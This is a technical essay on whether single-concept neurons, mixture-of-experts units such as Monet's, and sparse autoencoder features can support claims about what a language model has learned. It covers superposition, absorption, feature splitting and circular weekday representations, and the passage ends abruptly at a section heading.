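# Single-concept neurons and experts as a basis for claims about what a language model has learned

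## Neurons, experts and the claim under test

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Training sets its billions of internal numbers automatically, so even its builders cannot tell from its design what it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking for internal units with a recognisable job and tracing how those units affect one another. Much of this work relies on the hope that each unit could represent one concept that people can name. Researchers call such a unit monosemantic, and they call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic unit, found in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

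Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, try to build a model out of monosemantic units from the start. Each layer of their model, Monet, has 262,144 small networks called experts, built from shared parts, and only a small fraction of them act on any one token. They call the aim "transparent LLMs" (large language models), and they report that expert 147,040 of one version responds to chemical formulas and expert 73,329 to the names of U.S. states. In the blog post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a researcher who builds on Monet describes the goal as "interpretability as a structural property of the model", with nothing to reconstruct afterwards. If that worked, a list of what each expert responds to would also be a list of what the model knows.

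### What a list of labelled units would be good for

The most ambitious reason for wanting a complete list of a model's features is safety. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, whether or not people have a word for it. Testing a model's outputs covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue that a complete list would allow statements about all of a model's features at once, and so might catch dangers nobody had thought to test for. They concede that "there is no deception feature" is not quite the right statement to aim for, because a model that represents the world has to represent deceit as well. A more useful statement would be that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits (sets of units and connections that together produce a behaviour).

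Bricken and colleagues list more modest uses. With a good decomposition, one could measure what a feature contributes to a particular output, watch for it while the model runs, change the model's behaviour by turning it up or down, or show that the network has learned some property of its data. Each of these requires understanding only the feature in question. A claim that a model will *never* do something is much harder to support because it requires the whole list of features.

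The two best-known teams in the field have shifted effort away from producing the whole list. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical benefit. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that full decomposition was historically the main focus of Anthropic's team, but that its priorities "shifted substantially" over the past year, partly because misbehaviour in current models needs investigating now. These changes in priorities are weak evidence about whether the whole list could be produced.

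### A layer as a sum of neurons

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers then process each token separately, as a vector $x$ of a few thousand numbers. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Neuron $i$ compares the input with a fixed direction $k_i$, and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns the result into an activation $a_i$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds its output vector $v_i$, scaled by $a_i$, to the sum. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the interpretation of $k_i$ as a key and $v_i$ as the value stored under it. Many newer models multiply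 two such comparisons to get the activation, so each neuron has two input directions but still only one output vector.

For many vectors inside a model, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate all of a model's word vectors and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, which changes every coordinate but leaves the model's behavior the same. The hidden coordinates of a feed-forward layer are an exception, because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately. In their terms, these coordinates form a privileged basis. This makes it sensible to ask what a neuron stands for, but does not guarantee that it stands for anything in particular.

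In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. Circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the layer's output. With a better method for ranking the neurons, about 200 of them reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

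### Experts and sparse autoencoders

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer splits the feed-forward layer into many small networks and runs only a few of them on each token:

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad E_i(x) = V_i\, \sigma(U_i x).$$

A component called the router holds one vector $w_i$ for each expert and scores the expert by $w_i \cdot x$. The $k$ experts with the highest scores form the set $K$. The router converts their scores into positive weights $g_i$ that add up to one, and the remaining experts contribute nothing. Each expert $E_i$ is a feed-forward network and thus a sum of neurons, so an MoE layer is a sum of neurons that switch on and off in groups. We can ask what a neuron inside an expert stands for or what the expert as a whole stands for, and Monet's claim is about the expert as a whole.

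A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a finished model, to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is its strength on the input $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards a close reconstruction in which most strengths are zero.

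The "$\approx$" is there because SAEs recover a layer's output only approximately. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in a middle layer's output publicly available SAEs recover, and found about 70% for the model Gemma 2 2B and 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons recover all of it, because the layer's output is the sum of their contributions. A decomposition into experts also leaves out no part of the layer, which is an advantage of building the units into the model.

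### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues write that neurons corresponding to clean features seem to be rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. Labelling individual neurons is therefore not enough to identify the model's features, even if the neurons decompose the layer exactly.

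The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Call the features A (citations), B (HTTP requests) and C (Korean text), and let each be either on, with value 1, or off. The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

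The model stores the active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. When only A is on, the stored vector is $a$, which has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and −0.5 with each of the others. The ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. When A and B are both on, the dot product of −0.5 between their directions reduces each reading from 1 to 0.5.

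| Features on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neuron columns hold the coordinates of the stored vector. Neuron 1 goes up for citations and down, by the same amount, for HTTP requests and for Korean. Neuron 2 goes up for HTTP requests, down for Korean, and ignores citations. A researcher who collected the texts that push neuron 2 highest would find only HTTP requests, might label it an HTTP neuron, and would miss that it also responds to Korean. Each concept has its own clean direction, but neither neuron represents only one concept.

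Whether this helps depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is on for one token in a hundred, independently of the others, then 99% of the tokens with any active feature have exactly one, and the recovery fails on the remaining 1%. If each feature were on half the time, 57% of those tokens would have two or more, and the model would do better to give A and B a dimension each and drop C. Elhage and colleagues saw this switch when they trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when features were common, but stored extra ones when features were rare. The ReLU is essential, and they show that a purely linear network never does better by storing more features than it has dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate regime in the same kind of network,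 where some features overlap and others are missing.

The example is unrealistic in one respect, because its neurons can take negative values and those of an actual ReLU layer cannot. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden coordinates, and in those too the neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several as the features became rarer. They call it "very unclear" how far any of this carries over to full-sized language models.

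### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one of several explanations for polysemanticity, which is a property we can observe in a neuron. People often use "polysemantic" and "superposed" as if they meant the same thing.

Two neurons can represent two features as perpendicular directions halfway between the axes, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The features still don't interfere with each other, because projecting the activations onto either feature's direction gives 1 when that feature is on and 0 when it is off, whether or not the other is on. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would put one feature on each axis. No rotation can do this for the triangle, which has three feature directions and only two axes.

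Experimental evidence also supports the distinction. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They attribute this to the training objective.

Park and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to superposition, and they treat the small number of experts in ordinary MoE models as an obstacle to monosemantic ones. On this account, adding experts should help, because a model that mixes concepts for lack of units should separate them once it has enough. Adding experts would not necessarily remove polysemanticity that has another source.

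### Local and distributed representations

All this rests on an older contrast between local and distributed representations. In a local representation, one unit carries one concept. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the idea that neurons work this way the "local representation hypothesis". In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries the concept, and each unit takes part in many patterns. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a study of MoE models, describes the concept as "smeared" across neurons.

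"Distributed" covers two quite different kinds of code, though. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates them with an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons represent combinations of four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code uses eight, one per colour and one per shape, so a red circle activates two of them. A dense code needs only four, because each combination has its own on-off pattern, just as four bits can encode sixteen numbers.

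The compositional code is distributed in the sense that no single neuron stands for "red circle", but anyone could understand it completely by labelling its eight neurons. In the dense code, no neuron has a useful label. So a list of labelled units requires a unit for each component of an object or idea, but not for the whole.

Olah notes that a simple classifier trained on the local code's sixteen neurons could detect "red" without error by adding up the four neurons for red things, even though the code has no neuron for red itself. Being able to read a concept out of a model is therefore poor evidence that the model has a part devoted to that concept.

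### Three questions inside one claim

The step from "monosemantic experts" to "transparent LLMs" runs through three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Researchers use several criteria to decide whether a unit means one thing, and these can give different answers for the same unit. Park and colleagues label an expert by the tokens to which the router assigns it most strongly. This describes when the expert is used but leaves open what it adds to the output. The label can also fit those tokens loosely. They present expert 48,936 as the one for "Bay Areas", but seven of the ten tokens they print for it are the word "Water" in the names of water authorities, including those of El Paso and Portland.

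Three studies bear on whether units in real models meet whichever standard one chooses. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that inside MoE experts a single neuron often identifies a concept about as well as a larger group does. Ye and colleagues found ordinary neurons in several models nearly as interpretable as SAE features. On a test of whether units reveal known properties of a text, SAE features for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.85 and ordinary neurons 0.83, but a version of the model with random, untrained weights scored 0.80. Because the untrained model did nearly as well, the test is weak evidence about what the model learned. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons and showed that switching neurons off changed what the model did. This is better evidence that neurons are useful units, but two hundred neurons that jointly handle verb agreement need not each represent a single concept.

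Even if every expert in Monet passed the strictest test, the labels would not fully describe what the model has learned. The experts replace only the feed-forward layers, so the attention layers, which determine what information reaches the experts, would still have no labels. A missing label would also be ambiguous. If no expert is labelled "nerve agents", the model may have learned nothing about nerve agents, or it may put that knowledge together from correctly labelled experts for chemistry, medicine and military history.

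## What counts as a monosemantic unit

Researchers who call a unit monosemantic do not all mean the same thing. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used the word for neurons that correspond to "natural" features of the input, which leaves open what makes a feature natural. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a workshop paper from 2026, distinguishes five criteria in current use:

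- Coherent inputs: the inputs that activate the unit belong together.
- Reliable detection: the unit is active when a particular concept is present, and otherwise inactive.
- Short description: a few words of ordinary language capture the unit's behaviour.
- Single causal role: the unit does one job in the model's computation.
- No useful split: the unit does not break up into smaller components.

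Suppose a unit fires only on French text, but on just one French sentence in ten. The inputs that activate it are coherent, but it is a poor detector of French because it misses most French sentences. Even a unit that detects French well has no causal role if its output doesn't affect later layers.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two of the criteria, single causal role and no useful split, define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to one variable that matters in the model's computation, and splitting it must not improve the explanation at the chosen grain (the level of detail at which one counts concepts). The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. The short description criterion seems to be of the second kind.

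An example in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) supports this division. The counter in a program's loop holds one variable and does one job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher who collected the inputs on which it was high would find no pattern. If "monosemantic" is supposed to describe how a model works, the term should include the counter and exclude the French unit that later layers ignore.

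The definition has a weakness, though, because anyone can define one variable that is on for exactly the four kinds of text that activate the polysemantic unit from Bricken and colleagues, and then say the unit corresponds to it. Only the rule about splitting excludes this. If the model does different things with citations and with Korean, four variables explain its behaviour better than one. If later layers treated all four kinds of text alike, splitting would gain nothing, and the unit would count as monosemantic even if nobody had a word for what it represents. That is acceptable in a theory of how networks compute, but someone who wants a list of labelled experts also needs the short description.

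A unit's role can also vary with context. In small models, Smith looked at SAE units that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. They did so in the sentences he studied, but across the whole dataset, the examples that activated many of them most strongly suggested something more specific. He borrows Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use, and sees no reason why a network should use a unit the same way in every context. Anyone claiming that a unit has a single causal role therefore needs to state the range of inputs as well as the grain.

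### Three experts from Monet

Park and colleagues' main example of monosemanticity, among the experts whose top tokens they print, is a pair that respond to "Bay". Expert 54,136 responds to it in "Bayesian" and expert 48,936 in "Bay Area". Park and colleagues conclude from this that experts recognise concepts from context and do not rely on vocabulary alone.

All ten tokens printed for the Bayesian expert are the first piece of "Bayes" or "Bayesian", in phrases about hierarchical models, naive Bayes classifiers and exchange rates. A language model reads from left to right, so when it reaches "Bay" it has not yet seen "esian". The router must have used the earlier words to distinguish the statistical term from a geographical bay. The list doesn't show whether the expert also acts on text about Bayesian statistics when the name is absent, for instance on "posterior distribution", because an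 expert for the word and an expert for the subject could produce the same ten tokens.

Expert 48,936 does much worse, because only three of its ten tokens fit the label. Those three come from "Bay Area", and the other seven are "Water". "Names of American regions and their public bodies" would cover all ten, but that is a different concept from the one in the label.

Expert 232,717, labelled "Cartilage", comes from a version of Monet trained to chat. All eight of its printed tokens are the last piece of the word "cartilage", so its inputs are very coherent. Park and colleagues had the model describe this expert. They averaged the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) of the tokens that activate it, and asked the model "What is the meaning of the word X?" with the average in place of X. The four printed answers describe a thin protective membrane, a transparent layer that lines an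 organ, a gelatinous substance that supports tissue, and a tough outer layer of cells. The gelatinous substance comes closest, but a reader would be unlikely to guess cartilage from the four. This is only weak evidence against the expert, because the method passes the activating tokens through a small model, which may have introduced the error. And because the method starts from those tokens, even a perfect description would have revealed little about what the expert contributes.

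| Criterion | 48,936 "Bay Areas" | 232,717 "Cartilage" | 54,136 "Bayesian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Fails under its label, passes under a broader one | Passes on all 8 tokens | Passes on all 10 tokens |
| Reliable detection | Fails: 3 of 10 tokens fit | No false alarms shown; misses untested | No false alarms shown; misses untested |
| Short description | The printed label fails | The label fits, the generated descriptions do not | Passes |
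| Single causal role | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| No useful split | Untested, but the tokens form two groups | Untested | Untested |

The two bottom rows are supposed to define monosemanticity. Park and colleagues deleted experts and measured the effect, but they deleted them in groups, so the results do not isolate what any of these three experts does. Each Monet expert pairs two parts that it shares with other experts. To test for splitting, one could check whether the parts explain the model's behaviour better separately than as a pair, but the printed tokens are not enough to tell.

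### One concept or fifty

Expert 73,329, the expert for U.S. states, seems clearly monosemantic if we count kinds of place, since "U.S. states" is then one concept. Its ten printed tokens name seven states, with Virginia appearing four times. If we count individual places, however, "U.S. states" is fifty concepts. Smith raises the same problem with dogs. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" should count as a simple concept too.

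Under the criterion of coherent inputs, whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends on how finely concepts are divided. A unit is coherent relative to a list of concepts $C$ if all the inputs that activate it fall under a single concept on the list. Merging some of the concepts in $C$ gives a coarser list $C'$. Every unit that was coherent relative to $C$ is still coherent relative to $C'$, and some others will be too. If the merging continues until the list contains only "text", every unit is coherent. If each input has its own concept instead, the only coherent units are those that fire on a single input.

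A report that most of a model's units are monosemantic means little without the list of concepts used to judge them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". Researchers can write down the whole set for an artificial task and check each unit against it, but they can't do this for a language model. They can test whether a label predicts how a unit behaves on new text, but Zhang and Wang treat a good score as evidence rather than proof, because it depends on the granularity of the concepts, the test texts, and the models that write and judge the labels.

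Requiring reliable detection limits how broad a unit's label can be. Suppose expert 48,936 fires on 1,000 tokens of a corpus, in the same proportions as in the printed list, so that "Bay Area" fits 300 of them. The label "names of American regions and their public bodies" fits all 1,000, which makes the expert coherent, but if the corpus contains 50,000 such tokens, the expert misses 98% of them. Printed lists of top tokens don't show these misses because they include only tokens on which the unit fired.

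A neuron writes one direction, so it can pass on only a single number about a U.S. state. An expert can contain several neurons, so it could write one vector for Virginia and a different one for Iowa. The router would then be using the expert for one concept while the expert's output distinguished many. Tokens sorted by routing weight would look the same whether or not the output distinguished between states.

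### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many units an SAE has, so they can see how the units change as that number grows. Bricken and colleagues found a unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, it became three units, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. If larger SAEs only ever refined smaller ones like this, the choice of size would affect only the level of detail.

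In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a set of units that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 units, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the error in reconstructing the model's activations changed. The error falls if the new unit adds missing information, and rises if the smaller SAE already had that information and it is now duplicated.

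The sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 768 units was coarser than the one with 1,536 units, and it also missed some information entirely. Of the larger SAE's units, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations wherever that unit was active.

Other units in the larger SAEs each resembled several of the smaller SAE's units. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of colours and shapes, like Olah's. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six units, one for each colour and each shape, so that two are active for a blue square. It can also use nine units, one for each combination, so that only one is active. SAE training rewards having few active units, so an SAE with room for nine will tend to learn the nine, even if the model uses the six. On this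 account, a larger SAE's units can match the model's own less closely than a smaller SAE's do.

They trained a second SAE to split such combinations into their parts, using the output directions of an SAE with 49,152 units as its training data. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only the descriptions of a unit's parts, and it picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

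That is good evidence that the parts are informative, but weaker evidence that the model builds its representation of Einstein from them. The smaller dictionary accounts for 55% of the variance in the original directions, so it misses much of what is specific to each unit. Some of the parts also look more like associations than ingredients. For example, the parts of the rugby unit include references to Ireland, and those of the Android operating system unit include Californian cities. Splitting the units might help explain why a model connects Einstein with Germany, but it would not help explain how the model tells Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German physicist.

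Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one unit for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They do not regard this as a problem in itself, since both units are easy to find. They also describe a more harmful kind of splitting, which they call absorption. It arises when one feature implies another. For example, if a token is the word "short", it must start with S.

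Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short". On that word, the model's activation contains $s + w$. An SAE can reproduce this with two active units, one that writes $s$ for every S-word and one that writes $w$. It can also use a single unit that writes $s + w$ and leave the S-unit off for this word. Both give the same reconstruction, but the single unit incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

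Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four units recovered all of them. But when one feature occurred only together with another, the unit for the broader feature stayed off whenever the narrower one was active. They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. Unit 6510 of one SAE looks like a detector for words that start with S, and scores 0.81 on a scale that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it stays off for "short", and unit 1085, which responds to spellings of "short", adds the component for starting with S instead. Switching off unit 1085 had by far the largest effect on how strongly the model favoured S as the first letter. This effect disappeared when they first removed that component from the unit. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested,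 including hundreds of publicly available ones.

Anyone who inspected the strongest examples of units 6510 and 1085 would have judged both monosemantic. But one has gaps that nobody would predict from its label, and the other represents both a word's identity and its first letter. These problems only became visible in the causal experiment, which supports the view that coherent inputs and a short description are only evidence of monosemanticity.

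Whether experts absorb features in this way is an open question. Monet does not use an SAE's penalty, but its training rewards assigning each token to one expert with high confidence. This could cause an expert for cartilage to supply anatomical facts that a more general expert would otherwise supply.

### The strong feature hypothesis

A complete list of labelled units requires both a good definition of a unit and a model whose knowledge divides into such units. Smith uses the name "strong feature hypothesis" for the idea that a model's knowledge consists of discrete features, each with its own direction, and that people can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation.

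Smith distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent everything as directions from the weaker claim that they represent *many* features this way. He considers the weaker claim well supported. Supporters of the strong claim can point out that researchers keep finding interpretable units in larger SAEs that smaller ones lacked. They can also note that models recite facts for which nobody has found a unit, and infer that many units remain undiscovered. Smith objects that this inference only works if knowing a fact requires having a direction for it, which is the point in dispute.

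Smith's main argument against the hypothesis comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player probably has some internal picture of the board, but the rule for how knights move need not be written down anywhere in the player's head. It may just be how the player's circuits behave, in which case the knowledge is tacit. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because if using a rule always meant looking it up, one would need another rule for how to apply it, and so on without end. Smith adds the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that may choose a move because it did well in a search hundreds of moves deep, with the reasons recorded nowhere in particular. The argument about rules does not depend on this example, which has less force for language models. AlphaZero's search is a procedure wrapped around its network, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind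 inside a language model's weights.

He also doubts that a longer catalogue of units would always explain more. An SAE with one unit for every training example would describe the data perfectly but be worthless. In Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, Funes gives every number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system. Even a correct label may leave the mechanism unexplained. If we say a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic unit", we still don't know whether the unit detects Arabic letters or responds to grammar.

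A unit that is well defined inside the model also may not match any concept that people have a word for. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared SAE units with sememes, the elements of meaning into which some linguists analyse words, and found that several units together represent a sememe.

Monet requires only part of the strong feature hypothesis. An expert can write several directions, so a concept need not have exactly one. But "transparent LLMs" in the full sense would require knowledge to be discrete, with each piece stored in an expert that people can label. If tacit knowledge were spread over thousands of experts, labelling them all correctly would not make the model transparent, and neither would listing its directions.

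### Days of the week

Some concepts have a clear place in a model but no single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger open model, arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, then day $d$ sits at roughly

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

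Neither coordinate of the weekday circle makes a good unit. The cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and it is also the same for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The sine separates all seven days but puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes divides it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Real data meet this definition only to some degree, and the weekday circle scored high on their measures of irreducibility.

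They also used 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly. They then moved the model's representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector at that token with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector. They concluded that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in such tasks.

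Later work makes that conclusion look too strong. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model represents months in a circle, but it adds six to eight in ordinary base-ten arithmetic instead of moving round the circle. It gets 14, then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because moving the point on the circle changes the day the model starts from, and so changes the answer however the model does the addition. The experiment showed that the circle represents the day, but not how the model uses it. An intervention on an expert can mislead in the same way, because it may show that the expert matters for a task without showing what the expert does.

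*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" land a little towards Sunday, as if the circle recorded continuous time. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, naming a clock time moved a day by at most 6 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They tested only weekdays, which are already discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

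If that is right, the days of the week can be counted as one concept or seven. "Day of the week" is one variable with seven values, and representing it takes a plane, but "Monday" is also a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small group of SAE units can span the whole of a shape like this, or many units can each cover a patch of it. If each unit covers a patch, every unit might earn a label such as "Monday", but a list of the labels would leave out that the days form a cycle. An expert could in principle represent the whole circle because, unlike a neuron, it can write in more than one direction. Experts are therefore better candidates than neurons for single-concept units when a concept has this shape.

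### Is there one right decomposition?

The evidence on splitting makes it unlikely that SAEs of any size will yield a single definitive list of a model's features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such a list exists. They advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, since a decomposition can be useful even if it isn't the only one. Smith similarly thinks one good unit is enough to show that a model represents something worrying, and he still looks for such units, but he doubts guarantees that depend on having found them all.

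Researchers can choose the grain freely without making their results arbitrary. Once they decide to count kinds of place, it is a matter of fact whether expert 73,329 acts only on U.S. states, and whether breaking it up would explain more. A critic may still reply that if the researcher picks the grain, the labels describe the researcher as much as the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to decompose a network among the field's open problems, along with what a good mechanistic explanation is. Because the grain is a choice, a claim that the expert is monosemantic has to specify it.

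Supporters of Monet have a better answer than users of SAEs, because the model computes with its experts and researchers can't change them afterwards by picking another dictionary size. Still, Park and colleagues chose the number of experts, 262,144, before training, and nothing ensures that it matches the number of concepts a layer needs. Zhang and Wang describe what a mismatch does in SAEs, and the same reasoning applies to experts. If there are too few units, some concepts are missing or some units cover several, and if there are too many, several units share a concept or some are never used. The number of concepts also depends on how finely they are divided, so 262,144 could be too few for individual chemical compounds and far too many for school subjects.

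## Why training puts several concepts in one unit

If concepts get mixed because their directions overlap, a model that keeps very few units active at a time should mix them less. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues expected in 2022 that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models would have less superposition. An ordinary feed-forward layer computes every neuron on every token, so a neuron reserved for German text does nothing useful on a French page, and the model benefits if that neuron also represents something else. An MoE layer can skip the German neurons on that page, so reserving them for German wastes little computation.

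By October 2023, Anthropic's team had given up on sparse architectures as a complete solution. Bricken and colleagues write that they had expected models without superposition to be possible but to perform worse. After a long attempt, they judged the approach "more fundamentally non-viable". Counterexamples persuaded them, including their models with only one neuron active at a time. Neurons in these models still responded to several concepts, which the team traces to the loss that training minimizes.

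### Eight contexts and four units

Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and $\ln n$ if it spread probability evenly over $n$ candidates that included the right one. These values are in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

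Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a polysemantic neuron makes a better model than a single-concept neuron. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and there are four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model has to guess among three tokens whenever the neuron is silent, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

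The same thing happens with more units. Take eight equally frequent contexts, each with its own next token, and four units of which at most one is active. The layer has five distinguishable states, one for each unit and one in which no unit is active. If state $j$ covers $n_j$ of the $N$ contexts, the best prediction in that state is an even spread over $n_j$ tokens, so the average loss is

$$L = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\ln n_j.$$

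| Contexts on each unit | Contexts with no unit | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5 ln 4 = 0.693 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.375 ln 3 + 0.25 ln 2 = 0.585 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.75 ln 2 = 0.520 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.75 ln 2 = 0.520 |

The first row has four perfectly monosemantic units and the highest loss. The last two rows have the lowest loss possible with five states, and at least half of their units respond to two contexts. Since no two units are ever active together, their directions cannot interfere, and superposition is not involved.

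The formula does not depend on what the contexts are about. As long as the next tokens differ, mixing Korean text with HTTP requests in one unit increases the loss by the same amount as mixing two styles of citation. In real text, related contexts often share likely next tokens, so combining them increases the loss less, and some shared units would still look coherent.

The argument depends more on the assumption that all contexts are equally frequent. Moving a context that has no unit onto an occupied unit lowers the loss only if the contexts then on that unit, including the new one, make up less of the text than all the contexts that had no unit before the move. Suppose four contexts make up 20% of the text each, and four others 5% each. If each common context has its own unit and the rare ones have none, the loss is 0.2 ln 4 = 0.277, and no sharing improves on that. We should therefore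 expect sharing where the contexts without a unit add up to a lot of text, but not expect every unit to be polysemantic. Language plausibly meets this condition because it has so many rare topics.

Whether sharing helps also depends on the loss function. With squared error, a state that covers $n$ contexts has a loss of $1 - 1/n$ per token, and the average is 0.375 for every row of the table, so sharing doesn't reduce it. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can leave the monosemantic and polysemantic arrangements tied, and sometimes favours the monosemantic one. But language models don't train on squared error, and Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes of architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic.

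Sparse architecture can still help a great deal, even if it is not a full solution. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with cross-entropy loss while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. (An MoE model is sparse in a different sense, since nearly all its weights are nonzero but few experts run.) Circuits for simple tasks were about sixteen times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. When they checked the units of one circuit against the whole training distribution, some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. They describe keeping this interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved challenge.

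### What enough units would change

The advantage of sharing shrinks as units are added to the example:

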